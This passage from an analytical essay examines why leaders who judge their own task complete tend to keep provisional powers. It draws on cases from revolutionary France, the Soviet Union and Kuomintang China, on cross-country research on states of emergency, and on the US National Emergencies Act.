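Revolutionary governments have often promised to give up their special powers once they had changed society. To tell whether they had succeeded, they had to answer questions about other people, such as whether hostile classes still existed or whether citizens had learned to govern themselves. These questions are harder to settle than whether an enemy army is still fighting. The governments were usually also responsible for producing the change they were judging.

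### France: "revolutionary until the peace"

French voters elected the National Convention in September 1792 to write a new constitution after the overthrow of the king. The Convention finished it in June 1793 and voters approved it overwhelmingly, but it never came into force. France was fighting most of its neighbours, and several regions were in revolt. On 10 October the Convention decreed that the provisional government would be "revolutionary until the peace", as translated in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*.

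The decree put ministers and generals under the Committee of Public Safety, a small group of deputies who had to report to the Convention every week. The Convention had set up the committee in April "only for one month", according to Alpha History's *The Committee of Public Safety is formed (1793)*, and then renewed it month after month.

The government ran the war and decided whether to negotiate, so it had some control over when peace would come, even though peace looks like an observable event. The decree also left open whether peace meant treaties with every foreign enemy or an end to revolt at home as well.

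Republican troops took the rebel city of Lyon the day before the decree and beat the Austrians at Wattignies within a week of it. Even so, on 4 December the Convention passed a further law that formally instituted the revolutionary government, as Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Law of 14 Frimaire on Revolutionary Government enacted* records. On 19 December, republican troops recaptured the port of Toulon from the British and their allies. Six days later, Maximilien Robespierre, the committee's best-known member, told the Convention that success puts weak souls to sleep and spurs on strong ones. Enough dangers remained, he said in his *Rapport sur les principes du gouvernement révolutionnaire*, "to occupy all our zeal".

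Robespierre justified this in the same speech by arguing that a revolutionary government founds a republic, while a constitutional government preserves one. On this view, winning battles was only part of the task, so a victory did not oblige anyone to step down.

By the summer of 1794 the military danger was much smaller. The French beat the Austrians at Fleurus on 26 June and went on to conquer Belgium. Yet on 10 June the Convention had stripped defendants before the Revolutionary Tribunal of the right to a lawyer, and in the next seven weeks the tribunal sent more people to the guillotine in Paris than in all the time before. Robespierre's fellow deputies overthrew him on 27 July. Victory probably helped them, because they no longer needed the committee to save the country, but many also feared they would be its next victims.

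The Convention then cut back the committee's powers but went on governing. In 1795 it made peace with Prussia and Spain, replaced the unused constitution with a more conservative one, and required voters to choose two thirds of the next legislature from among the Convention's members. It sat until 26 October 1795, according to New World Encyclopedia's *National Convention*. France was still at war with Britain and Austria, and a general peace came only in 1802. The government had continued after victories and then closed without a general peace, so its stated ending condition did little to determine when it ended.

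### The Soviet Union: no date for the end of the state

Karl Marx wrote that a period of transition would separate capitalism from communism, and that during this period the state could only be a "revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat". The working class would use the state to suppress the former owners. Once no classes were left, the state would have nobody to suppress and would wither away.

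In *The State and Revolution*, written a few months before he took power in 1917, Lenin refused to say when the state would disappear. Even after the capitalists had gone, he argued, a state would have to enforce pay according to work. It could disappear completely only when people worked willingly and took what they needed. That depended on how quickly production grew and habits changed, which, he wrote, "we do not and cannot know".

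Lenin did not mean this as a licence for unlimited rule. He expected armed workers to suppress the few former owners with almost no special machinery. He thought most administration required only literacy, simple arithmetic and writing receipts, so everyone could soon take part. Ralph Miliband, a Marxist political theorist writing in 1970, found it remarkable how far Lenin took the idea, since in Lenin's account the state is already well on its way to dissolving immediately after the revolution.

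Lenin had, in effect, chosen a default under which the power lapses by itself. He named no one to judge when the state was no longer needed because he thought habit would make it unnecessary without anyone deciding so. This left no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the party and the people about whether dangerous enemies remained. By the mid-1920s, the Soviet text *The State Withers Away* already conceded that the transition was becoming ["apparently quite prolonged"](#).

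 *The State Withers Away* explained the delay by the "steps backward" that the working class had had to take since coming to power.

### Stalin rules on the class struggle

Joseph Stalin gave the party a reason to expect more danger as it succeeded. In July 1928, during a dispute over taking grain from the peasants by force, he told the party's Central Committee that class struggle would sharpen as socialism advanced. He argued that no dying class in history had given up its position without organising resistance. The argument had some basis, since seizing grain and land did provoke resistance. But his rival Nikolai Bukharin pointed out that, on this theory, the country would face a civil war just before it reached socialism.

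Under the stopping rule, every quiet period raises the probability that the task is done. Stalin instead held that progress was a sign that the enemy was about to fight harder, so it was no reason to relax. In March 1937 he added that a real saboteur would do good work from time to time to win trust, which meant that even a good record could no longer clear anyone.

Between those two speeches, in November 1936, Stalin presented a new constitution and announced that the main battle was over. He said that the landlords, capitalists and kulaks (richer peasants) were gone, leaving only workers, peasants and an intelligentsia drawn from them, whose interests did not conflict. The constitution promised everyone an equal vote by secret ballot, including the priests and former kulaks whom earlier rules had excluded.

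Stalin told the same congress that the constitution preserved the dictatorship of the working class and the Communist Party's leading position. He argued that rival parties exist only where classes have hostile interests, and that the Soviet Union no longer had such classes. He thus used the party's victory over its class enemies to justify letting it rule alone.

Less than eight months after the constitution took effect, the political police received orders to shoot or imprison former kulaks and other "anti-Soviet elements", with a quota for each region. Police records for 1937 and 1938 show about 680,000 executions. Some historians think the new voting rights contributed to the repression, because local party bosses feared what former kulaks might do in the elections due that December. The party dropped its plan for competing candidates, so the ballot had only one name. The category of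 enemy also widened, far less innocently than categories did in the dot experiment, until it included Bukharin and others who had led the revolution.

In March 1939 Stalin (1939) told a party congress that some comrades were asking why, with nobody left to suppress, the party did not help the state to die away. He replied that Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, had assumed that socialism would win in most countries at about the same time, whereas the Soviet Union was alone. He said the capitalist states around it were sending in spies and assassins and waiting for a chance to attack. Military suppression at home had "died away", he said, and the army, the "punitive organs" and the intelligence service now faced outward. He said the state would remain even under communism unless the capitalist encirclement ended.

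The foreign danger was real. German troops entered Prague five days after the speech and invaded the Soviet Union two years later. The danger was a good reason to have an army, but it doesn't explain why Soviet citizens could not choose between parties. Stalin connected it to politics at home by claiming that followers of Bukharin and of Leon Trotsky had spied for foreign powers since the first days of the revolution, and that the party had noticed only in 1937 and 1938. The charges were false. They also implied that treason could go unseen for twenty years, so no period of calm could show that the danger had passed. Since only revolutions abroad could end the encirclement, Soviet citizens could do little to satisfy the new condition.

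### An empty verdict of completion

After Stalin died in 1953, his successors released most of the political prisoners. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, said that the capitalist encirclement no longer existed. In its 1961 programme, the party announced that the dictatorship of the proletariat had fulfilled its historic mission, that the country's internal development no longer required it, and that the Soviet state had become a "state of the whole people".

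The Soviet party kept its power. According to the programme, the state would have to last until communism was complete, and the party's role would grow because building communism was a large, complicated task that needed skilled leadership. Chinese communists objected that a state, as Marx had defined it, is always the rule of one class over another, so a "state of the whole people" was a contradiction in terms. They thought the Soviet party had declared the class struggle over too soon, but they were not asking it to step down.

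No law had made the Soviet Communist Party's powers depend on the dictatorship of the proletariat, so none of them lapsed when the party declared the dictatorship complete. New party rules in 1961 required regular turnover on party committees and limited how long most members could serve, but the next congress dropped these requirements in 1966. The 1977 constitution repeated that the dictatorship had achieved its aims and named the party as the "leading and guiding force" of society. The party lost this legal monopoly in 1990, after partly free elections and huge demonstrations.

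Declaring the task complete can therefore change nothing. The largest improvement in Soviet citizens' lives, the end of mass terror, came years before the party declared the dictatorship over. In Taiwan, the 1991 announcement mattered because the National Assembly had repealed the emergency provisions and its old members had a set date to leave. Anyone drafting an ending condition should list the powers that will lapse when the holder, or anyone else, finds that the task is done. Otherwise the holder can acknowledge success and keep its powers by taking on a new task.

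### Sun Yat-sen's school for citizens

The Kuomintang's period of political tutelage in China had the more modest aim of teaching people to govern themselves. The idea that they were not ready was already familiar. In *清末《新民丛报》与《民报》论战中的“国民”议题*, a study of debates about citizenship before the 1911 revolution, Lai (2018) notes that the imperial government put off a parliament until 1916 on these grounds. Only 0.42 percent of the population could vote in its 1909 elections for provincial assemblies. Lai finds that reformers and revolutionaries, who disagreed about much else, both accepted that a constitution needed sufficiently qualified citizens.

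Sun Yat-sen, the revolutionary who founded the Kuomintang, accepted this too, but he thought people could learn. In *Selections from A Program of National Reconstruction*, Sun (1918) remarks that nobody keeps a boy out of school because he cannot read. He thought China needed a republic as a boy needs school, with a far-sighted revolutionary government as the teacher. Without this training he expected disorder, and he could point to the civil wars that followed the founding of the republic in 1912.

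Sun's plan had three stages: military rule, political tutelage and constitutional government. In the 1918 version, each district would live under a provisional constitution for three years and then elect its own officials. Six years after the whole country became stable, the self-governing districts would send representatives to a national assembly, which would adopt a permanent constitution.

In April 1924 Sun replaced these dates with tests. Under his *Programme of National Reconstruction*, a district would become self-governing once it had a completed census, a land survey, an efficient police force and roads throughout. Its people also had to pledge themselves to the principles of the revolution and be able to exercise four rights: electing officials, recalling them, proposing laws and voting on laws in referendums. When every district in a province had passed, constitutional government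 would begin there. When more than half the provinces had reached that stage, a national congress would adopt a constitution. Three months after the election that followed, the revolutionary government would resign.

The requirement that every district pass is strict, because one failing district could keep the whole province under tutelage. If a province has 70 districts, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of passing by a certain date, the province has less than a 3 percent chance of being ready by then.

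The programme doesn't say who would decide whether a district had passed, so the decision fell to the government that ran the tutelage. That government was also supposed to send trained officers to help districts prepare. If a district had no roads or proper police, this reflected the government's work at least as much as the people's ability to govern themselves. A government that tests whether its people are ready is therefore also assessing its own work, and it has an interest in blaming them for a bad result.

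Such a tutor can also do more harm than a general who only delays reporting a victory. In the stopping rule, the holder waits for evidence about a task whose progress he does not control. But a tutor who enjoys his position can keep p low by teaching badly, then truthfully report that his pupils are not ready, and even an impartial examiner would agree. Outside supervision, which the League of Nations tried with its mandates, would help only if the supervisor could also hold the tutor responsible for slow progress.

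### Hu Shih's objection

The Kuomintang had reunited most of China by the end of 1928 and declared that tutelage had begun. In June 1929 its Central Executive Committee limited tutelage to six years, ending in 1935, and ordered the counties to complete self-government by the end of 1934. These dates appear in *從訓政到憲政* ("From Tutelage to Constitutional Government"), a detailed history of the transition.

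That year Hu Shih, one of China's leading scholars, published a series of attacks on how the party governed. He pointed out in *Failure of Law in Nationalist China* that Sun's earlier plans had included both time limits and a provisional constitution, and that the 1924 programme mentioned neither. A reader who knew only the programme might think tutelage could go on indefinitely without any basic law. Hu called this "a grave mistake" and asked for a provisional constitution that would bind the government as well as the people.

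Hu had examples of what happened without one. In April 1929 the government issued a decree protecting personal rights against individuals and corporations, but not against government bodies. Eleven days later, news came that soldiers had flogged a merchant in Tangshan until he could hardly move. A Shanghai official had proposed that courts accept a certificate from a provincial party branch as conclusive proof that someone was a counter-revolutionary. When Hu wrote to the head of the judiciary about this proposal, the censor stopped newspapers from printing the letter.

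In a second article in 1929, Hu turned to tutelage itself. People learn self-government by practising it, he argued, so constitutional government is itself the training. He also took up Sun's comparison with a schoolboy. Chiang Kai-shek and the other generals had never seen a republic at work either, Hu wrote, and they too should be sent to school. The party accused him of what *Time* called "the treason of destructively criticizing a dead man's ideals". (It later forgave him. From 1938 to 1942 he was China's ambassador in Washington, as the introduction to Hu's *Power of Freedom* (2022) recounts.)

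The scholar Jiang Kanghu made a similar argument in his *Letter to Chiang Kai-shek* (1930). He wrote that even elementary schools now taught practical skills through practice. He also suggested that party members might oppose constitutional government because they feared for their positions.

Hu's objection is a serious problem for any test of readiness. If people can show that they can vote sensibly only by voting, they cannot pass until the tutor lets them vote. Sun's plan partly met this problem by having people practise in their own districts before they elected a national government. The objection applies more strongly to the Kuomintang, which was slow to allow even this local practice.

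Constitutional government can also start too early. Sun could argue that the republic of 1912 had failed because it skipped the period of training, and in the 1930s several of Hu's colleagues argued that China needed a strong central government before it adopted a constitution. Hu answered that democracy was kindergarten politics, suited to beginners, while a good dictatorship required exceptional talent. He could also have said that soldiers, not inexperienced voters, had destroyed the first republic.

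### The missed date and the war

In 1931 the government adopted a provisional constitution with 89 articles. Hu had asked for a constitution, but this one contained few of the limits he wanted. The party's congress would exercise governing power on behalf of the future national assembly, and the party's Central Executive Committee would interpret the text. In the same year a new security law set prison terms of five to fifteen years for promoting doctrines incompatible with Sun's. The law left people free to argue for few alternatives during a period that was supposed to teach them to choose their rulers.

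The party then set one date after another for the assembly that would adopt a permanent constitution, as *從訓政到憲政* records:

| When the party decided | Date for the assembly | Why it did not meet |
|---|---|---|
| December 1932 | March 1935 | Party leaders were still revising the draft constitution |
| December 1935 | November 1936 | Officials had not finished the elections |
| February 1937 | November 1937 | Full-scale war with Japan began in July |
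| November 1939 | November 1940 | War made travel too difficult |
| May 1945 | November 1945 | The political situation changed after victory |

*從訓政到憲政* blames the Japanese invasion for extending tutelage from six years to twenty. This is convincing for the years from 1937 to 1945, when Japan held much of eastern China, including the capital, and nobody could have organised a normal national election. Japanese obstruction had already delayed voting in parts of the north in 1936.

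But the six years ran out in 1935, two years before full-scale war with Japan. Japan had already seized Manchuria in 1931, and the government was also fighting the Communists and had little control over some provinces. These obstacles don't explain why so little happened in the areas the government did control. A law on elected county councils took effect in March 1933, yet hardly any counties had set up a council by 1937. Progress was faster during the war. By April 1944, 530 of the 1,103 counties under a reformed system of local government had provisional councils, although these were not freely elected.

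The Japanese threat could also be a reason to hurry. In April 1932 a conference the government had called to discuss the national crisis asked the government to end tutelage on time. That December Sun Yat-sen's son, Sun Ke, persuaded the party to speed up work on the constitution to unite the country against Japan.

The party was also reluctant to give up control of the result. Under the 1936 election rules, local officials would nominate ten candidates for each seat, the government would cut the list to three, and voters would choose from those. In 1937 the government gave up its power to narrow the list, but it reserved 240 seats for its own appointees. Full members of the party's central committees already had automatic seats, and the new rules extended these to alternate members.

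The assembly met in November 1946, without the Communists, who boycotted it. It adopted a constitution on 25 December, which took effect exactly a year later, according to the Taiwan Politics Database's *The Constitution of the Republic of China*. By then about 65 percent of counties had councils, whereas Sun had wanted every district in more than half the provinces to be fully self-governing first. The party had abandoned that sequence in the 1930s, when it decided to call the assembly early because local self-government was taking too long. Tutelage ended without anyone finding that the people were ready. Less than four months after the constitution took effect, the new National Assembly set much of it aside with the Temporary Provisions, which Taiwan kept until 1991.

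## Cross-country statistics on how temporary powers end

Famous cases can't show how often provisional powers outlast their tasks, because hardly anyone writes about a flood emergency that lapsed after thirty days. Recent research sometimes has the same weakness. *Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026) compares five countries where democracy declined quickly after 2010, including India and Hungary. Such a study can trace how a government used emergency powers against its rivals, but it leaves out the governments that took similar powers and gave them back.

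The United Nations made some of the first attempts at a fuller list. In 1982 the French jurist Nicole Questiaux classified real emergencies by how they departed from a model in which a government announces, limits and ends the emergency. Her types included emergencies that were never announced and ones that had become permanent. Leandro Despouy, an Argentine lawyer, then kept a yearly list of states that declared, extended or ended an emergency. By 1997 he had counted about 100 states and territories that had been under one at some point since 1985. In a 2018 report on emergencies and terrorism, Fionnuala Ní Aoláin warned that governments were also moving emergency powers into ordinary law. Egypt did this in 2021, and a list of declared emergencies would show it as an ending. None of the three worked out how many emergencies had outlasted the danger.

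### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 to see whether democracies decline more often during emergencies. They measured democracy with ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that surveys more than 3,000 country experts, and matched these with two sources on declared emergencies (Lührmann and Rooney, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019). By these ratings, democracy eroded substantially or broke down in 54 cases.

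Lührmann and Rooney found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The increase is relative, so if two in a hundred democracies began to erode in an ordinary year, three and a half in a hundred would do so under an emergency. The first version of their paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the size of the effect evidently depends on choices the researchers made.

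Causation is harder to establish. A ruler who wants to dismantle a democracy may declare an emergency as one step among many, and would have done much of the damage without it. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) acknowledged this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. The crisis that prompted the emergency may also do the damage by itself. The essay *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism is less likely to weaken a democracy through emergency powers than through the growth of a repressive state apparatus or the rise of populist politics. Lührmann and Rooney took account of economic development and inequality, but this doesn't solve either problem. The experts who rate a country also know whether it is under an emergency, and some may lower its rating for that alone.

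Even if emergencies do cause democratic decline, that doesn't mean they last too long. Turkey's government declared an emergency after the failed coup of July 2016. It jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, and changed the constitution to give the president more power. After two years, it let the emergency lapse. Turkey would be among the worst cases in a study of democratic decline but unremarkable in a study of how long emergencies last.

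### Who may end an emergency

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have spent years comparing the emergency provisions of constitutions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book *State of Emergency*, lists six questions that every constitution with such provisions must answer, at least implicitly. The third is who can declare the emergency over. They think it reasonable to give this power to someone other than whoever exercises the emergency powers, which is more or less Rossiter's ninth criterion.

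The index they built to compare 351 constitutions nevertheless has no component for it. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more power for the executive. Half of it measures how easily a government can get into an emergency: who declares it, who must approve, and on what grounds. The other half measures what the government gains, such as power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the press. Two constitutions can therefore get the same score even if parliament can end the emergency under one of them and only the president can under the other. (Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71, one of the highest figures they mention. The average is 0.31, for democracies and autocracies alike.)

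Linda Camp Keith counted the constitutions that limit an emergency to a set period and make extensions depend on the legislature. Just under 19 percent of those she surveyed had such rules in 1979, and 35.9 percent did by 2017. Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report that most constitutions set an automatic limit, usually of two to six months. Both findings can be right, because a constitution may set a limit and still let the executive extend it alone. Some constitutions are stricter than Keith's test. South Africa's requires an absolute majority to approve an emergency the first time and three fifths for each renewal.

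Using the index, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easy to do so. They also found that natural disasters kill more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. They take this as a sign that rulers use the powers for their own benefit. But badly run countries may also tend to have both generous emergency clauses and poor ambulance services.

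*Returning to the Status Quo Ante* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024), another chapter of the book, has the result closest to self-judged termination. It followed 850 emergencies and measured how long each country took to regain its earlier level of civil liberties and institutional quality. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, which is surprising given the famous cases. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, as the stopping rule predicts if extra powers raise b, the holder's private gain from staying. Some countries may never have recovered. But the study measured when liberties returned, not when the emergency legally ended, and either can happen without the other.

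*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations, or about one in seven, as unconstitutional. The book's *Introduction* defines an emergency as unconstitutional if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its powers during it, or kept it going past the constitution's maximum term. Only the last of these is a late ending, so at most one emergency in seven outlasted its constitutional limit, and probably far fewer did.

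That figure is low, but it is weak evidence that emergencies end on time. A government that can get its emergency renewed has no need to break the rules, and Mubarak's parliament renewed his for three decades. A country could also reduce its number of unlawful emergencies by abolishing the limits, since an emergency with no maximum term can't last longer than the law allows. Strict rules give a government more to violate, which may be why emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them.

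### The Covid emergencies

Emergencies are difficult to compare because one country may face an earthquake and another a coup, but in 2020 nearly every country faced the same virus at about the same time. Italy declared an emergency on 31 January. In *This time is different*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) report that 99 governments, almost exactly half of the world's total, had done so by 10 May. At least 125 did so at some point in the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, despite the shared threat, the political advantages and disadvantages of a declaration largely explained which governments made one.

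Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of when Covid emergencies ended, and the individual dates vary widely. Portugal's ended in April 2021, Italy's in March 2022, Thailand's in September 2022 and that of the Philippines in July 2023. Hungary replaced its Covid emergency with one about Ukraine. The World Health Organization ended its global emergency on 5 May 2023, Healio's *WHO says COVID-19 no longer a global public health emergency* (2023) reported, and the United States ended its federal one six days later. The WHO's date is a poor benchmark for national emergencies, because a global emergency can continue after a particular country's has passed. Measured against it, Italy and Portugal gave up their powers a year or two too early, which few Italians or Portuguese would accept. Even for a disease with daily figures for deaths and hospital admissions, there is no agreed date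 from which to measure a late ending.

The American states are easier to compare, because every one of them declared an emergency. Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022) counted how many were still in force on 25 February 2022:

| Party control of the state government | States | Emergency still active | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats hold the governorship and both chambers | 14 | 12 | 86% |
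| Republicans hold the governorship and both chambers | 23 | 8 | 35% |
| Divided | 13 | 5 | 38% |

A few months later close to 35 states had ended theirs, according to Governing's *Most States Have Ended Their COVID Health Emergencies*.

Local outbreaks hardly differed enough to explain a gap this wide between the parties. One explanation is that Democratic governors liked their powers more. Another is that Democrats and Republicans honestly disagreed about how dangerous it was to stop too soon (L in the stopping rule) and how much harm another month of emergency would do (c). Two officials with no wish to stay in power would then still have given up their emergency powers at different times. Many of these declarations also restricted very little by 2022. They gave states access to medical stockpiles and let them waive ordinary regulations, so a governor could have good reason to keep one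 in force after mask mandates had ended.

The Network for Public Health Law's *COVID State Emergency Declarations as of May 23 2023* (2023) lists five US states that declared another COVID emergency after an earlier one ended. In Wisconsin an emergency expired in May 2020, the governor declared new ones in February 2021, and the state supreme court struck them down at the end of March. A second declaration is one of the few signs in the records that the first emergency may have ended too early. It isn't proof, since a new wave of infections can be a new emergency. Most studies of emergencies don't check for second declarations.

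Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) rated 144 countries on violations of democratic standards during the pandemic, such as restrictions on the press or emergency measures with no time limit. They found major violations in 37 countries in the spring of 2020. The number fell to 24 in the next quarter and 20 in the one after, then stayed at 19 through the first half of 2021. Most governments that improved did so within months, while a smaller group, including Sri Lanka, China and Saudi Arabia, kept its restrictions. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship between violations and deaths from Covid, which makes public health a poor excuse for the violations.

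The Pandemic Backsliding Project ended these ratings in June 2021, when many of the emergencies were still in force. One of the two main worries it had named was that governments would keep emergency powers after the situation improved, but the data end too early to show how often that happened.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful Covid emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, whereas in their earlier data, unlawful emergencies were more likely in autocracies. The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in countries whose constitutions had more permissive emergency clauses. The latter finding doesn't fit the explanation that democracies broke more rules because their rules were stricter. It seems clear that a pattern found in emergencies over coups and earthquakes can reverse in a pandemic, so it would be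 rash to apply any of these results to a new kind of task.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

A president's term limit is a date, so nobody has to judge whether a task is finished, and it is fairly easy to count those who stay. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) traced the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. In an article quoted by Democracy Chronicles' *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints*, three of the researchers say about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two thirds of those succeeded.

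By these figures, a little over a fifth of the presidents stayed on. That share is much lower than the famous cases suggest, but much higher than Wilson found for Rome's dictators. The dictators had less to gain by staying than a president, who gets years in charge of a modern state by defeating a term limit. The count leaves out presidents who lost an election or fell in a coup before their time was up, and those who survive to the limit may be unusually good at holding on to power.

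The presidents who stayed relied on a series of legal strategies, as Versteeg told UVA Law, and seldom just ignored the date. In Rwanda, for instance, a 2015 referendum changed the constitution so that Paul Kagame could run again. A fixed date prevents a leader from judging whether the task is done, but he can still try to change the date. How hard this is depends on who else must agree. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines whether compliance with term limits differs depending on whether the two chambers of a legislature vote on amendments jointly or separately.

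Data on term limits therefore give the best available estimate of how often leaders try to stay past a fixed end date. No comparable figure exists for leaders who decide for themselves when to leave, so nobody can tell whether a fifth is high or low.

### Separating the judge from the crisis

No dataset appears to sort provisional powers by who could end them and record how long each outlasted its task. *Emergency powers in democratic states* (Rooney 2019) describes perhaps the closest dataset, which codes the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012. Researchers could match these rules to when emergencies ended, but the result would be easy to misread.

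Comparing average durations can exaggerate the effect of letting rulers judge their own emergencies, because parliaments tend to let the executive decide when a severe crisis is over, and severe crises can last longer whoever decides. Suppose that severe crises last 24 months and mild ones six, and that nobody ever overstays. If 80 percent of self-judged emergencies are severe, compared with 20 percent of those that parliament can end, the self-judged ones will last 20.4 months on average and the others 9.6. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that self-judgment more than doubles the length of an emergency. Differences between countries can also cause bias, since those with strong parliaments and courts are more likely both to appoint an outside judge and to have rulers who leave on time.

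The average length of completed emergencies would err in the other direction, because it would leave out the cases that matter most, the emergencies that haven't ended, such as Israel's, which has been running since 1948.

A better study would start from one shock that hit many places at once, as Covid did. The researchers would record who could end each emergency under the rules in force before the shock, and what happened if nobody acted. They would track the danger with a figure the government doesn't control, such as hospital admissions, and fix in advance the level at which they would treat the emergency as over. They would then measure the gap between the date the figure fell to that level and the date the emergency legally ended, counting early endings as well as late ones.

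The American states offer only a limited test of how emergency rules affect endings. Their rules differ a great deal and all of them declared Covid emergencies, but there are only fifty states, and party is hard to separate from the rules. Of the 14 states that Democrats fully controlled, only two had ended their emergencies by February 2022, which leaves almost no variation within that group for the rules to explain. Changes in the rules aren't much help if the emergency itself caused them. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters gave their legislature the power to end an emergency by a simple majority, and it ended the Covid one within weeks. But the legislature had proposed the change because it already thought the governor had kept the emergency going too long, which weakens the case as evidence for the effect of an outside judge.

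Court rulings that end an emergency on a technicality would be more useful, because their timing has little to do with how serious the danger is. Researchers could compare the state with similar ones where the emergency continued. If the danger grew no faster there than elsewhere, the governor had probably kept the emergency in place too long. This test would still cover only disease emergencies, where hospitals publish weekly figures. For a task such as preparing a people for self-government, nobody has proposed a measure of completion that both the regime and its critics would accept, so researchers cannot calculate the gap between finishing the task and giving up power.

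## The record of expiry dates and renewal votes

Drafters who can't define when an emergency is over can still give the powers an expiry date. The powers then lapse by default, and nobody has to judge whether the task is done. But the holder of the powers can often renew them with only his own consent or his party's.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in effect in the United States, the oldest dating from the bank failures of 1933. Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which requires a president who declares an emergency to name the laws he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, as Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

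The Act reversed the default but still lets the president decide whether an emergency continues, through a short notice that nobody has to approve. President Carter declared the oldest surviving emergency in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended the emergency into its forty-eighth year because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries were still implementing the agreements of January 1981. The second reason has some force, since those agreements rest partly on orders issued under the emergency. But Carter declared the emergency over a hostage crisis, and normal relations with Iran are a much more distant goal than ending that crisis.

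The Congressional Record for 5 November 2026 lists four notices renewing emergencies. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) reports that the House met for two minutes that day and the Senate for 29 seconds, and that neither held a vote. Zhang's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026) reports that in September the president had renewed the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the 25th consecutive year.

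The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists what happened to each emergency up to June 2026. Presidents declared 29 between 1979 and the end of 2000. They later revoked 21 of these, though in four cases only to fold them into a newer emergency. Six were still in force, and two had expired because no president renewed them. Most of these older emergencies ended, mainly because a president decided to end them.

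At least five emergencies on the list seem to have ended because a president did not renew them. Most of these no longer mattered by the time they expired. One was the swine flu emergency of 2009. Another, from 1980, covered trade restrictions on Iran that the government had already lifted in 1981. A third concerned Russian uranium, and a newer emergency already protected the same property.

The Federation of American Scientists counted 38 emergencies in force in February 2021 (FAS, 2021). By 5 November 2026 the Brennan Center counted 51, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Much of the increase comes from new declarations, including ten by President Trump in 2025 alone. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

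### How Congress lost its veto

The 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way. Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In practice, Congress now needs two thirds of both chambers to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Under India's 1978 amendment, the government needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to continue an emergency.

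The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency, but for more than forty years neither chamber held a vote. This did limited harm while presidents were restrained. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein 2025) counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most sanctions. All five followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. Both chambers voted twice that year to end it, but he vetoed both resolutions, and Congress did not reach the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

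Congress has ended one emergency, the one over Covid, in April 2023. This was separate from the public health emergency that lapsed that May. President Biden opposed the resolution but signed it. He had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

A majority can also protect the president by avoiding a vote. The Act sets a timetable in calendar days for bringing a resolution to the floor. In March 2025, when opponents wanted to end the emergencies behind Trump's new tariffs on Canada and Mexico, the House majority resolved that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day for this purpose.

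In April 2025 Trump declared an emergency over the trade deficit in order to impose tariffs. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, that the 1977 law does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling did not end these emergencies. According to the Brennan Center's list, Trump renewed the trade deficit emergency on 24 March 2026, a month after the ruling.

### Bills to make Congress vote

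Several bills would end an emergency unless Congress approved it. The Brennan Center's *Bill Introduced in Congress to Limit Abuse of Emergency Powers* (2023) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which a declaration would expire after 30 days without approval. Approval would last a year, and Congress would have to vote on each renewal. Representative Chip Roy drew up a new version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* in 2026. The House's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025) would also set a 30-day limit. The law professor Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, would set a shorter limit. EconoTimes reports that he and Joshua Braver propose 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session.

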